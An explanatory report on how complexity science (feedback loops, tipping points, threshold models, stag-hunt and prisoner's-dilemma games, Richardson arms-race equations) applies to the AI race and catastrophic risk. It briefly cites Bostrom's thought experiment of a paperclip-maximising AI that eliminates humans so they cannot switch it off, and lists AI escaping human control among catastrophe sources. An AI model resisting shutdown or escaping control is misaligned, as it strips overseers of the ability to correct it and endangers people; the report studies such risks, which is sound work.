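# Complexity Science and the AI Race: Feedback Loops, Tipping Points and Catastrophic Risk

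## Feedback, tipping points and emergence, and what a race in AI is

Complexity science is the study of systems whose many parts affect one another, such as ecosystems, cities and financial markets. Some researchers now apply its tools to competition in artificial intelligence (AI). They ask how competing companies or states could cause a worldwide disaster that none of them wants. Most of the tools predate this work. Ecologists developed some of them by studying lakes, and sociologists developed others by studying crowds and neighbourhoods.

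Global catastrophic risk is the risk of serious harm to humanity worldwide, up to extinction. A common threshold is the death of a tenth of the world's population. Because such a disaster could happen in any year or never, modellers often describe it by a hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Even small rates add up over time, so with a constant hazard of 1% a year, the chance of avoiding such a disaster for a century is about 37%.

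An AI race is competition in which developers or states gain by advancing AI sooner or further than their rivals, and in which safety work takes time or resources. For example, a company that spends two months testing a finished model for dangerous behaviour launches it two months later, so a rival that skips the tests can reach customers first. The staff and chips that run the tests also cannot work on the next model in the meantime. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China. The United States and China also compete as states, for military and commercial advantage.

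*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists the AI race as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, accidents inside organisations and AI systems that escape human control. It describes the race as pressure to deploy AI in unsafe ways "despite this being in no one's best interest", and classes the cause as structural, meaning that the danger comes from the competitors' situation and can arise without malice or mistakes. However, either half of the definition of a race can fail to hold. Safety work earns back its cost if customers pay more for a safer system, and competitors have little reason to race if coming second is almost as good as coming first.

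In this report, racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means keeping the most advanced capability from improving faster than safety does. Developers can hold back, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when each paused some of its training in 2026, but a developer that does so alone bears the whole burden.

### Loops, nonlinearity and emergence

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) quotes Herbert Simon's definition of a complex system as a large number of parts that "interact in a non-simple way". Much of that interaction takes the form of feedback loops. In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to more change in the same direction. This is usually called positive feedback, even when its effects are harmful. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms that predict house prices, where the predictions influence what people pay, and what people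 pay goes into the next predictions. A balancing loop counteracts a change, as when a thermostat turns the heating off because the room has warmed up.

AI systems that help to build their own successors would form a reinforcing loop as well. The generation time is how long a system takes to help build its improved successor. If every generation takes equally long and multiplies capability by the same factor, growth is exponential. If the first generation instead takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into two years. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, meaning growth that would reach infinity at a definite date if its equation kept holding. Real growth would run out of chips or electricity before then, so the equation must fail by that date at the latest.

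Nonlinearity means that effects are out of proportion to causes. A hundred extra cars can bring a motorway near its capacity to a standstill but have no effect on an empty one. The jam is also an example of emergence, a pattern of the whole that arises from interactions between the parts and that no part intends or contains. Each driver moves forward and brakes when the car in front brakes, yet the jam moves backwards along the road. Once drivers learn from the jam and leave earlier or try another route, the traffic is a complex adaptive system, because its parts change their behaviour in response to the pattern they have made. AI developers do the same when they revise their plans after a rival's announcement.

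### Tipping points in the strict sense

A tipping point is a value of some condition beyond which a system moves by its own dynamics to a different lasting state. One short equation contains the whole idea:

dx/dt = h + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, dx/dt is how fast it changes, and h is an external condition. The term x acts as a reinforcing loop because it pushes a state above zero further up and a state below zero further down. The term −x³ acts as a balancing loop that is weak near zero but outweighs x further out. *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements* (Kohler, Wunderling and colleagues, 2021) describes cubic equations of this kind as the common way to model a system that tips. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model for climate tipping* (2020) uses the same equation for parts of the Earth's climate, with h proportional to global warming.

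*From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) describes how a shallow lake may have two lasting states. In the clear state, plants keep algae and stirred-up sediment down, which keeps the water clear. In the turbid state, too little light gets through for the plants to return. In this example, x is near −1 when the lake is clear and near 1 when it is turbid, and h is the supply of nutrients, measured from a middling level so that it can be negative.

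An equilibrium is a state that does not change, so dx/dt must be zero. When h is 0, there are stable equilibria at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0, where the reinforcing term amplifies any small departure. As the nutrients slowly rise, the clear state moves up from −1, reaching about −0.63 when h is 0.38. The lake still recovers from small disturbances at that point, but the unstable equilibrium has moved down to about −0.52. At h = √(4/27), roughly 0.385, the two equilibria meet and disappear. At 0.39 the only equilibrium left is near 1.16, and the lake moves there with no further push.

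Returning h to 0 does not bring back the clear state. The system settles at the turbid state, 1, which is stable when h is 0 and lies close by, whereas the clear state is on the far side of the unstable point. Clear water returns only if h is lowered past −0.385, where the turbid state disappears. Between −0.385 and 0.385, both states are possible, and only the system's history determines which one it is in. A system shows hysteresis when undoing the change that tipped it does not bring back the old state. Physicists coined the word for magnetised iron, which keeps its direction of magnetisation after the field that set it is gone.

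The equation also suggests that there may be a warning before a tipping point. In a stable state, a small disturbance dies away at a rate of 3x² − 1, which is 2 when h is 0, about 0.19 when h is 0.38, and 0 at the tipping point. Slower recovery from shocks is therefore an early-warning signal, a statistical change in a series of measurements that can precede a tipping point.

Real lakes do not always follow this equation. Krueger and colleagues also report studies in which algae rise in line with nutrients over the years, with no sign of two stable states. The equation describes what a tipping point is, but it takes measurement to tell whether a given lake or an AI race has one.

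People often use "tipping point" to mean just a moment when things speed up. Exponential growth gives that impression because its curve looks flat and then steep, but it has no tipping point. Every doubling is like the last, and there is no threshold or second state for the system to enter. Scientists also define the term in different ways. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) starts from a generic definition, a state in which a small change in parameters can greatly change the system's properties, and notes that many writers add abruptness and irreversibility. Krueger and colleagues find that abruptness alone is neither necessary nor sufficient. Water, for instance, freezes abruptly but thaws when the heat returns.

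Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, go further and doubt that the term is very useful. They point out that ice-sheet loss feeds on itself and cannot be reversed, but is not abrupt on human timescales. Summer sea ice in the Arctic, an early textbook case, seems to shrink in step with warming and looks reversible. They also cite climate models in which the Atlantic overturning current sometimes collapses and sometimes survives under identical emissions, so no single level of warming marks the threshold. Their criticism of climate research applies at least as strongly to AI, where nobody has measurements of comparable quality. A claim that an AI race has a tipping point should specify the state, the condition that changes, the feedback that would hold the new state in place, and whether reversing the condition would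 restore the old one.

A system can also tip while h stays inside the safe range. According to Hastings and colleagues, this can happen through random fluctuations that carry the system over the divide, a single large shock, or change too fast for the system to follow, even if it would have absorbed the same change at a slower pace. This last case resembles the familiar worry that institutions could adapt to AI capabilities over decades but would be overwhelmed if the same capabilities arrived within two years. The resemblance is only suggestive until someone identifies the critical speed.

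### A crowd of one hundred

The term came from sociology. Kopp and colleagues trace it to work by Morton Grodzins and Thomas Schelling on racial segregation in American neighbourhoods. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) applied Schelling's idea of a threshold to any yes-or-no decision whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others make it. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does.

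Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the window still breaks, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them, although the crowds differ only by one step in one person's threshold. The size of the riot is emergent, and a survey of average attitudes would not reveal it.

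Such a neat row of thresholds may never occur in practice, so Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average threshold of 25 and varied only its spread. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters climbs slowly to about six. Just beyond that, it jumps to nearly 100. The mathematics is the same as for the lake. A low stable outcome meets an unstable one and both disappear, leaving only the high one.

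The sensitivity depends on people being implausibly exact. In the 1978 model, a person with a threshold of 2 never acts when only one other person has acted, however long the wait. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced that rule with a probability of acting that rises smoothly around the threshold, and allowed people to drop out again. This small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability, because occasionally someone acts early and fills the gap. Macy and Evtushenko also note that the original paper contained no empirical test, but they accept its central point that a group can get stuck in an outcome that does not match its members' preferences. They found that the effects of chance grow with the size of the group. An AI race has only a handful of developers, so randomness would presumably smooth it less, and a single company's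 threshold could matter a good deal.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Threshold models take each person's preferences as given, while game theory derives choices from payoffs. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two games recur in the literature on AI races. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both end up worse off than if they had kept silent. In the stag hunt, which goes back to a story by Rousseau, hunters who stay together catch a stag, but any of them can leave to chase a hare, and the rest then get nothing. The payoffs below are for one developer facing one rival and are invented for illustration.

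| Game | Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | 4 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Race | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets 1 more by racing than by holding back, whatever the rival does. In the only equilibrium, both race and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both held back. Trust does not help, because a developer who is certain that the rival will hold back still gets 1 more by racing.

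In the stag hunt, each developer does best by matching its rival, so there are two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race. A developer's better choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. If that probability is p, restraint earns 4p on average and racing earns 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better only when p exceeds two thirds. In a larger group with the same payoffs, two thirds is a tipping point like the unstable point in the lake. If 70% of developers hold back, the others gain by joining them, but if only 60% do, those holding back gain by giving up, and the group slides into a race. Persuading a few of them to hold back again does not reverse the slide unless the share rises above two thirds.

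Only the stag hunt, then, has two stable outcomes between which a group can tip. Restraint could also collapse quickly in a prisoner's dilemma, but it was never stable there, so the collapse would be a tipping point only in the loose sense. Mutual racing is a coordination failure in both games, because everyone would be better off if all held back, but no one gains by changing course alone. In a stag hunt, credible assurance that the others will hold back is enough to fix this. A prisoner's dilemma needs different payoffs. For example, a penalty that cuts the lone racer's reward from 4 to 2 would turn it into a stag hunt. Much of the disagreement over AI races is about which game the developers are in, and nobody has measured the payoffs.

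Researchers have studied the AI race using maps of its feedback loops, four families of mathematical model, experiments and strategy games, the record of the race, and statistical tests for an approaching tipping point. These kinds of evidence are far from equal in what they can show. A model can establish that disaster follows from certain assumptions without establishing that the assumptions hold in San Francisco or Beijing, while a record of events may leave the causes in dispute.

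## Maps of the feedback loops: qualitative analyses of AI and catastrophic risk

In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) prefer to speak of a single global catastrophic risk to which many hazards contribute, because almost all of them would do their damage through the same worldwide system of trade, politics and technology. Researchers in the field have often listed asteroids, volcanic eruptions, pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI separately, and the paper's authors argue that such lists confuse risk with hazard. The harm from an eruption, for instance, depends on what lies near the volcano, and even a moderate one could do worldwide damage if critical infrastructure clusters around it.

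In their framework, a hazard is the event or process that directly sets off the harm, and vulnerability is the property of a system that determines how large the resulting catastrophe is. Amplification occurs when the damage outgrows the hazard's direct impact. A latent risk is dormant now but becomes active if the world enters a certain state. In a nuclear war, for example, the explosions would be the hazard, and a colder climate that ruined harvests would amplify the damage. People are vulnerable because much of the world's food comes from a few staple grains. The depletion of easily accessible fossil fuels is a latent risk, since survivors might be unable to industrialize again without them.

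Arnscheidt and colleagues trace many hazards to selection that acts on parts of the world, such as companies, rather than on the world as a whole. A company that profits from extracting oil or releasing a model early tends to grow, even if the practice endangers everyone, and regulators have not removed the incentive. Vulnerability builds up in a similar way, because a supplier that saves money by holding no spare stock can undercut one that prepares for a crisis. Connections between suppliers help with small shortages but allow large failures to spread. Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate this with a borrowed thought experiment in which a hundred ladders lean against a wall. Tying them together makes each one less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all do. They count advanced AI among the hazards that the world creates for itself, and attribute the pace of its development largely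 to economic and geopolitical pressure. They also insist that describing the risk as systemic should not excuse the handful of companies that lead the race.

The article is a review with no new data. It supports each link with examples from other work, such as the container ship Ever Given, which blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. This is good evidence of amplification, but going from billions of dollars to the death of a tenth of humanity is an extrapolation. Trade through the canal resumed once the ship was free, which illustrates Arnscheidt and colleagues' point that amplification does not require a tipping point.

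### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by an AI far more capable than people. One of her examples is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips eliminates humans so they cannot switch it off. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, surveillance and job losses, gradually weaken society until some further event causes a collapse.

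She describes both routes in four stages. A perturbation, such as a software bug in one AI model, starts the process. It spreads through a network when other systems that depend on the model fail too. In the cascade that follows, the effects grow as they travel, because each system builds on the faulty output of the last or the disturbance returns through a feedback loop. Finally, past some threshold, the whole system transitions to a different state.

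In the decisive case, a single AI causes the disruption and can reach nearly every part of society. Each gain in resources makes its next gain easier, and no balancing loop is strong enough to stop it. In the accumulative case, many AI systems do local damage that spreads along particular paths, and each disruption leaves society less able to correct itself. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative case with a story set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs and fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then causes blackouts on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

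The attack she calls the tipping point is, strictly speaking, a push to a system already close to one. In the equation for the lake, dx/dt = h + x − x³, when h is 0, a push of 1 carries the lake from its clear state to the unstable point, beyond which it turns turbid. When h has risen to 0.38, a push of about 0.11 is enough. A decisive catastrophe is like an enormous push to a healthy lake, while an accumulative one is like a slow rise in h followed by a modest push.

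Nobody, including Kasirzadeh, has worked out what x and h would be for a society. She mentions catastrophe theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with sudden transitions of this kind, but says a detailed application is beyond the paper's scope. She leaves the evaluation of critical thresholds to other work and lists dynamic models of the loops among the things researchers still have to build and validate. Her paper explains how a gradual catastrophe could happen but does not estimate how likely one is.

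One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without causing human extinction. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is tightly connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic shows how quickly a local crisis can become global, but most economies recovered, so it offers little support for the idea of an irreversible collapse.

### Loops among companies, states and machines

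AI safety researchers commonly sort dangers into accidents and misuse. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) adds a third category, structural risk. It defines this as the dynamics that arise from developing and deploying advanced AI within society, including chains of action and reaction, incentives and imbalances of power. For example, if commercial pressure leads a company to release a model without proper tests and the model fails, the failure is an accident, but the pressure that led to it is structural.

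Kilian sorts structural risks into three categories by cause. The first is existing social conditions, as when a tradition of publishing software openly helps unsafe models to spread. The second is the AI systems themselves, as when recommendation algorithms polarise voters. The third is harmful feedback loops, which include the AI race. Companies release systems early to stay ahead, governments invest in AI for national security, and the public money intensifies the commercial competition. Between states, American distrust of China's programme to merge civilian and military research contributed to restrictions on advanced chips, which in turn accelerated China's chip production. Kilian concedes that it is hard to tell which cause comes first, since each kind sets off the others.

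Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, examine feedback loops between AI systems. They warn against looking only at equilibria, because systems that learn from one another may never reach one. For example, Q-learning, a common learning method, finds the best strategy under modest conditions when a single agent uses it alone, but several agents with partly conflicting goals may cycle endlessly through strategies as each adapts to the others. Some learning rules lead to chaos, where tiny initial differences produce entirely different outcomes, and in certain models chaos becomes the norm as the number of agents grows. Most of this research concerns small, abstract games, and Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in the most capable AI systems of the time.

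The main real-world case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Algorithms that trade far faster than people can drove trading volume to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. In simplified terms, falling prices led programs to sell, and their sales pushed prices lower. Traders needed this speed to compete, but it left the people overseeing the algorithms little time to react.

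Hammond and colleagues report that later studies concluded the algorithms did not cause the crash, although they contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. Prices recovered most of their losses that afternoon, so the feedback loop amplified a shock without moving the market to a lasting new state. Hammond and colleagues suggest that such problems could become much worse if a handful of AI models made the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents, which might then all sell at once. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) construct hypothetical scenarios, including one with similar herding among AI agents that trade electricity. They write that research on the subject is only beginning.

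### A causal loop diagram of the AI race

A causal loop diagram consists of quantities that can rise or fall and arrows that show which affects which. A plus sign on an arrow means that a change in the first quantity moves the second in the same direction, and a minus sign means that it moves the second in the opposite direction. A diagram of the flash crash needs only two quantities, the price of shares and the volume of automated selling. A lower price leads to more selling, so the arrow from price to selling has a minus sign. More selling leads to a lower price, so the arrow back also has a minus sign. The loop is reinforcing because a fall in price leads to a further fall.

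A feedback loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs, including zero, and balancing if it has an odd number. Each minus sign reverses the direction of a change, so after an even number the change comes back in its original direction. A thermostat's loop is balancing because more heating makes the room warmer (plus), while a warmer room means less heating (minus).

The same method works for two AI developers, A and B. If A speeds up, B has less time for safety testing before it loses customers to A, so B tests less. Less testing lets B move faster, which puts A under the same pressure. This rivalry loop has four minus signs and is reinforcing. The table adds three loops that pass through A's speed of development.

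| Loop | Path round the loop | Minus signs | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | A's speed →(−) B's testing →(−) B's speed →(−) A's testing →(−) A's speed | 4 | Reinforcing |
| Revenue and investment | A's speed →(+) A's capability →(+) revenue →(+) spending on chips and staff →(+) A's speed | 0 | Reinforcing |
| AI builds AI | A's speed →(+) A's capability →(+) research done by AI →(+) A's speed | 0 | Reinforcing |
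| Accident and restraint | A's speed →(−) A's testing →(−) accidents →(+) restraint →(−) A's speed | 3 | Balancing |

A reinforcing loop can also improve safety. If A slows down, B has time for more tests and slows down too, which relieves some of the pressure on A.

The rivalry loop is a long-standing idea. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how one company's cuts to safety spending give its competitors a reason to cut theirs, possibly until winning the race is barely worth it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same argument. Some behavioural evidence also supports it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which players responded to their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

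Whether real developers form this loop depends on their payoffs. They form it in a stag hunt, where B's choice depends on A's speed. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, A's speed doesn't affect B's choice, so the map would have no arrow from one to the other.

There is less evidence for the other loops. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) supports one part of the revenue loop by pointing out that a system with many users attracts more. The AI-builds-AI loop could weaken if each improvement made the next one harder to find. The loop from accident to restraint works only if someone who learns of the accident has the power to slow development. Much of the remaining support is expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts can revise their judgements after reading one another's comments. One participant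 did so after coming to think that competition could cause severe harms through corner-cutting on safety, pressure to deploy and possibly AI systems that improve themselves.

### Strength, delay and the charge of fitting everything

The signs show the direction of each effect, but they cannot tell anyone which loop will win. Let v be the amount by which the pace of development exceeds the pace of safety work, let a be the combined strength of the reinforcing loops, and let b be the strength of the balancing loop. In the simplest case,

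dv/dt = (a − b)v

The gap grows exponentially if a is larger than b and closes if b is larger, but the diagram is the same in both cases. The size of an effect also matters in Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises. In the model, two firms share a risk of disaster as they advance. They can race for ever if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

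A loop's strength can also change with the state of the system, as in the lake equation, so a judgment about which loop is stronger may hold only for the present state.

Delay causes further trouble. Suppose restraint responds to the gap as it was some time τ ago, because governments need time to investigate an accident and pass a law:

dv/dt = av(t) − bv(t − τ)

Even when b is larger than a, a long enough delay produces swings that grow instead of dying away. Someone using a shower with long pipes, for example, may turn up the heat, feel no change, turn it up again and then scald themselves. Similarly, if AI capability doubled every six months, a law that came two years after an accident would apply to systems sixteen times as capable as the one that failed.

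A diagram with both reinforcing and balancing loops fits any outcome unless it specifies their strengths and delays. Its author can attribute escalation to the reinforcing loops and a slowdown by developers to the balancing one. Kasirzadeh discusses a related objection, that it may be impossible to track or predict the combined effect of many small disruptions. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because it helps people decide which thresholds and interactions to monitor. But monitoring thresholds requires at least a rough idea of where they are, which she leaves to later work. Kilian proposes an index that would combine measures such as the spread of AI, its military use and society's dependence on it. The index would rely on proxies and qualitative judgement, as Kilian acknowledges, and there has been very little simulation of how these forces interact.

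A better defence is that drawing a map helps researchers find variables and interactions they have left out. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, likewise says the purpose of mapping is to find places where a small intervention could have a large effect, without trying to predict everything. Arnscheidt and colleagues give an example from the food trade. When prices jump after a failed harvest, governments often restrict trade to protect their own people, which usually pushes prices up further. Someone who studied only the harvest would miss the effect of these restrictions.

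In the AI race, disclosure is a missing variable of this kind in the loop from accident to restraint. A government will not act on an accident that a company keeps secret. If the company would lose customers by admitting the accident, stronger competition gives it more reason to stay silent. The rivalry that makes accidents more likely would then also weaken the loop that is supposed to correct them. An analyst who listed accidents and secrecy as separate problems could easily overlook this connection.

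Researchers can also test individual arrows, even when they can't test the whole diagram. If the players who fell behind in the race game had become more careful, the minus sign between A's speed and B's testing would have been wrong, at least for that game.

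## Arms-race equations: rivals who react to each other's build-up

A causal loop diagram leaves out how strong each arrow is. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist who studied the causes of the two world wars, included those strengths in a pair of equations for military rivalry. Countries X and Y have armaments x and y, which could stand for weapons or for yearly military spending:

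dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The term ay represents X's reaction to its rival, so X arms faster the more weapons Y has. The term −mx represents cost, because a large arsenal is expensive to keep and leaves less money for expanding it. The constant g represents grievance, the hostility or ambition that would lead X to arm even if Y had no weapons. Y's equation works the same way. The two reaction terms form a reinforcing loop, and each cost term forms a balancing loop.

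If X adds one unit of arms and keeps it, Y builds up until its extra costs offset its extra reaction, which happens when y has risen by b/n. X responds by adding a/m times b/n, or ab/(mn). If this is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the build-up levels off, but if it is above 1, each round is larger. The race is therefore stable only when mn is greater than ab, and x then settles at (ng + ah)/(mn − ab).

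If two identical countries have m = n = 1, g = h = 1 and a shared reaction strength r, their armaments settle at 1/(1 − r), which is 5 when r is 0.8 and 20 when r is 0.95. When r is 1.05, they never settle. The table shows how armaments change in countries that start with none.

| Reaction strength r | After 2 units of time | After 10 | After 50 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 5.0 | Settles at 5 |
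| 0.95 | 1.9 | 7.9 | 18.4 | Settles at 20 |
| 1.05 | 2.1 | 13.0 | 224 | Never settles |

After 2 units of time, the races at 0.95 and 1.05 differ by only about a tenth, so an observer could hardly tell from early figures which of them has a limit.

The model has a threshold at r = 1 but no hysteresis. If r falls from 1.05 back to 0.95, armaments return to 20 however high they have climbed, whereas the lake stays turbid after the nutrients fall. Above the threshold, armaments grow without limit instead of settling into a second lasting state, so the threshold is not a tipping point in the strict sense. Grievances affect only the level of the steady state. Doubling g and h raises it from 5 to 10 but cannot make a stable race unstable.

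When g and h are negative, which represents goodwill, the outcome depends on how heavily armed the countries are at the start. With both at −1 and r at 1.05, armaments balance at 20, but two countries that start at 19 disarm completely and two that start at 21 race without limit. Lowering r below 1 ends the race even after it has begun.

### When reactions come late

Governments need time to learn of a rival's build-up, pass a budget and build the weapons. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, therefore let each country respond to x and y as they were some time τ earlier. Even if mn is greater than ab, the steady state then survives only while τ is below a critical delay:

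τ = π[(m + n) − √((m + n)² − 4(mn − ab))] / [4(mn − ab)]

For the identical countries above, this simplifies to π/(2 + 2r). When r is 0.8, the critical delay is about 0.87, or ten and a half months if one unit of time is a year. With a longer delay, the countries overshoot, one above its steady level while the other is below, and a full cycle takes about four times the delay. An earlier analysis put the critical delay three times too high, according to Faria and Martynyuk.

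Growing swings turn into a lasting cycle only if something limits them. In the model, whether this happens depends on how hostility changes as arsenals grow. If hostility levels off, the countries can alternate indefinitely between build-up and détente, but if it accelerates, there is no stable cycle and the arms race keeps escalating. This analysis applies near the steady state and for delays close to the critical one, and it uses no data on actual rivalries.

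The critical delay also depends on the assumption that countries respond late to their own costs as well as to their rival. If each country responded to its own costs at once, mn > ab would guarantee stability however late it reacted to its rival. The instability comes from delay in the balancing loops, as in the shower with long pipes. An AI company knows its own chip bill long before it knows its rival's plans, which makes such cycles less likely, but it can't quickly cancel a data centre that it has agreed to pay for.

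### Tests on military spending

To test Richardson's equations, researchers estimate a and b from past budgets and check whether they are reliably above zero. *Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2009) reports that these tests have had limited success. Results for the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, seemingly the obvious case, are ambiguous and depend on how researchers set up the equations. Numerous tests on Greece and Turkey have found no clear evidence of an arms race. India and Pakistan are one of the few pairs for which researchers have consistently found a reaction.

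*Rivalry Dynamics* fits eight versions of the model to Indian and Pakistani data from 1972 to 2020. Six use ordinary least squares, which finds the best-fitting line, and two use the generalised method of moments, which can help when each variable influences the other. A rival's spending raised a country's military budget, and the country's own spending in the previous year lowered it, as Richardson's reaction and cost terms predict. Sheikh and Aslam also applied the generalised method of moments to this pair. *Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) looks for a long-run relationship to which the two budgets return after drifting apart. The evidence for an arms race is disputed even for these two countries. Dunne and colleagues cite a 1994 analysis by Oren, based on the level of hostility between them, in which the apparent arms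 race disappears.

Dunne and colleagues also examined 136 countries between 1988 and 2003, comparing each country with itself over time. Rivals' military spending had a small positive effect on a country's own, but the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they left out most members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the combined spending of neighbours and other countries relevant to a country's security had a clear positive effect. One explanation they offer is that countries try to keep up with their neighbours' latest equipment whether or not they feel threatened. The weak result for rivals does not rule out particular arms races, because it is an average over very different countries and mostly covers years after the Cold War.

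Part of the difficulty is statistical. Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou (2000), in *The econometrics of arms races*, discuss identification, the problem of separating the effect of interest from other explanations for the same data. For instance, two countries' military budgets may rise together because both economies are growing, without either country reacting to the other. Dunne and Smith, in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, point out that reaction strengths are also unlikely to stay constant over time. Rattinger, in *From War to War to War*, allowed for this by analysing Israel and four Arab states separately for 1956–67 and 1967–73. He measured weapons and manpower instead of budgets, a choice that Richardson's theory leaves open.

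Even clear evidence that rivals react to each other would not show that their arms race is unstable. Positive values of a and b mean that the rivals respond to each other, but the build-up grows without limit only if ab is greater than mn. India and Pakistan, for example, could react to each other for decades and still be heading for a steady state.

### Attack capability against prevention

A 2026 model applies similar equations to AI-assisted cyberattacks on financial institutions. In the last chapter of a preliminary paper, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, describe a contest between an attacker's capability, A, and a defender's stock of preventive measures, P. Prevention here means taking away opportunities for irreversible damage, for example by revoking credentials or removing a destructive tool. With p for the defender's rate of preventive work,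 the equations are:

dA/dt = A(μe^(−θP) − δ)

dP/dt = p − ξA

Without prevention, attack capability grows at rate μ and becomes obsolete at rate δ. Prevention slows that growth by leaving fewer targets worth attacking, and θ measures the strength of this effect. Each unit of attack capability also opens new vulnerabilities at rate ξ, which weakens prevention. Detection does not appear in these equations because Nagaraj and Lee assume that noticing an irreversible attack cannot undo it.

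The two sides balance when A equals p/ξ and P equals ln(μ/δ)/θ, but the balance is unstable. A slightly stronger attacker wears down prevention, and weaker prevention lets the attacker grow faster. On one side of a dividing line through the balance point, prevention keeps growing and attack capability dies away, which the paper calls containment. On the other side, prevention falls to zero in a finite time and attack capability grows without limit.

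The ratio p/ξ, the defender's rate of work relative to the rate at which attack capability opens new vulnerabilities, determines how much attack capability the defender can withstand. The paper's illustrative values are μ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, θ = 1, p = 0.3 and ξ = 0.5, which put the balance at A = 0.6 and P ≈ 1.6. If P starts at 1, the result is containment when A starts at 0.35 and runaway when A starts at 0.45. Raising p to 0.4 from the outset also contains the attacker that starts at 0.45. If the defender waits until A has passed 0.8 while P is still below 1.6, the same increase no longer prevents runaway. This model therefore has hysteresis, unlike Richardson's model with positive grievances.

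Nagaraj and Lee state that neither side in their model optimises anything and that they claim no strategic equilibrium. The defender works at the same rate p even while it is losing. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) instead models a cyber contest in which both sides keep adjusting their investment towards whatever works best against the other. Under certain conditions on how quickly the attacker's AI erodes the defences, that contest settles at a single equilibrium from any starting point. The runaway in Nagaraj and Lee's model may therefore result partly from assuming that the defender never responds.

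Another doubtful assumption is that attack capability fades once there is little left to attack. AI models also get better at hacking as developers improve their coding ability, which will continue even if banks become safer. Nagaraj and Lee identify the growth rate of offensive AI capability as the crucial unknown, and all their numbers are illustrative.

### What x would mean for AI developers

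Applying Richardson's equations to AI companies requires choosing what x measures. Spending is the easiest figure to find, but much of it pays for data centres that serve existing customers. Computing power used to train new models would be a better measure of the race, but companies disclose little about it. Rivals care most about capability, but it has no natural unit, so the equations cannot treat a model that scores 80% on a test as twice as capable as one that scores 40%.

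The cost term also fits AI poorly. A warship brings in no revenue, whereas a successful AI model may earn more than it costs to run and so pay for its successor. In that case m is negative, x grows even without a rival, and the condition mn > ab no longer guarantees stability. Rapid growth is also not evidence that companies are reacting to each other, because they may be responding to the same customer demand.

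AI development also involves more than two competitors. If five identical developers with m = 1 each react to all four rivals, the race escalates without limit once the reaction to each rival exceeds 0.25. If they react only to the leader, the threshold stays at 1. Nobody has established which case is closer to how the companies behave.

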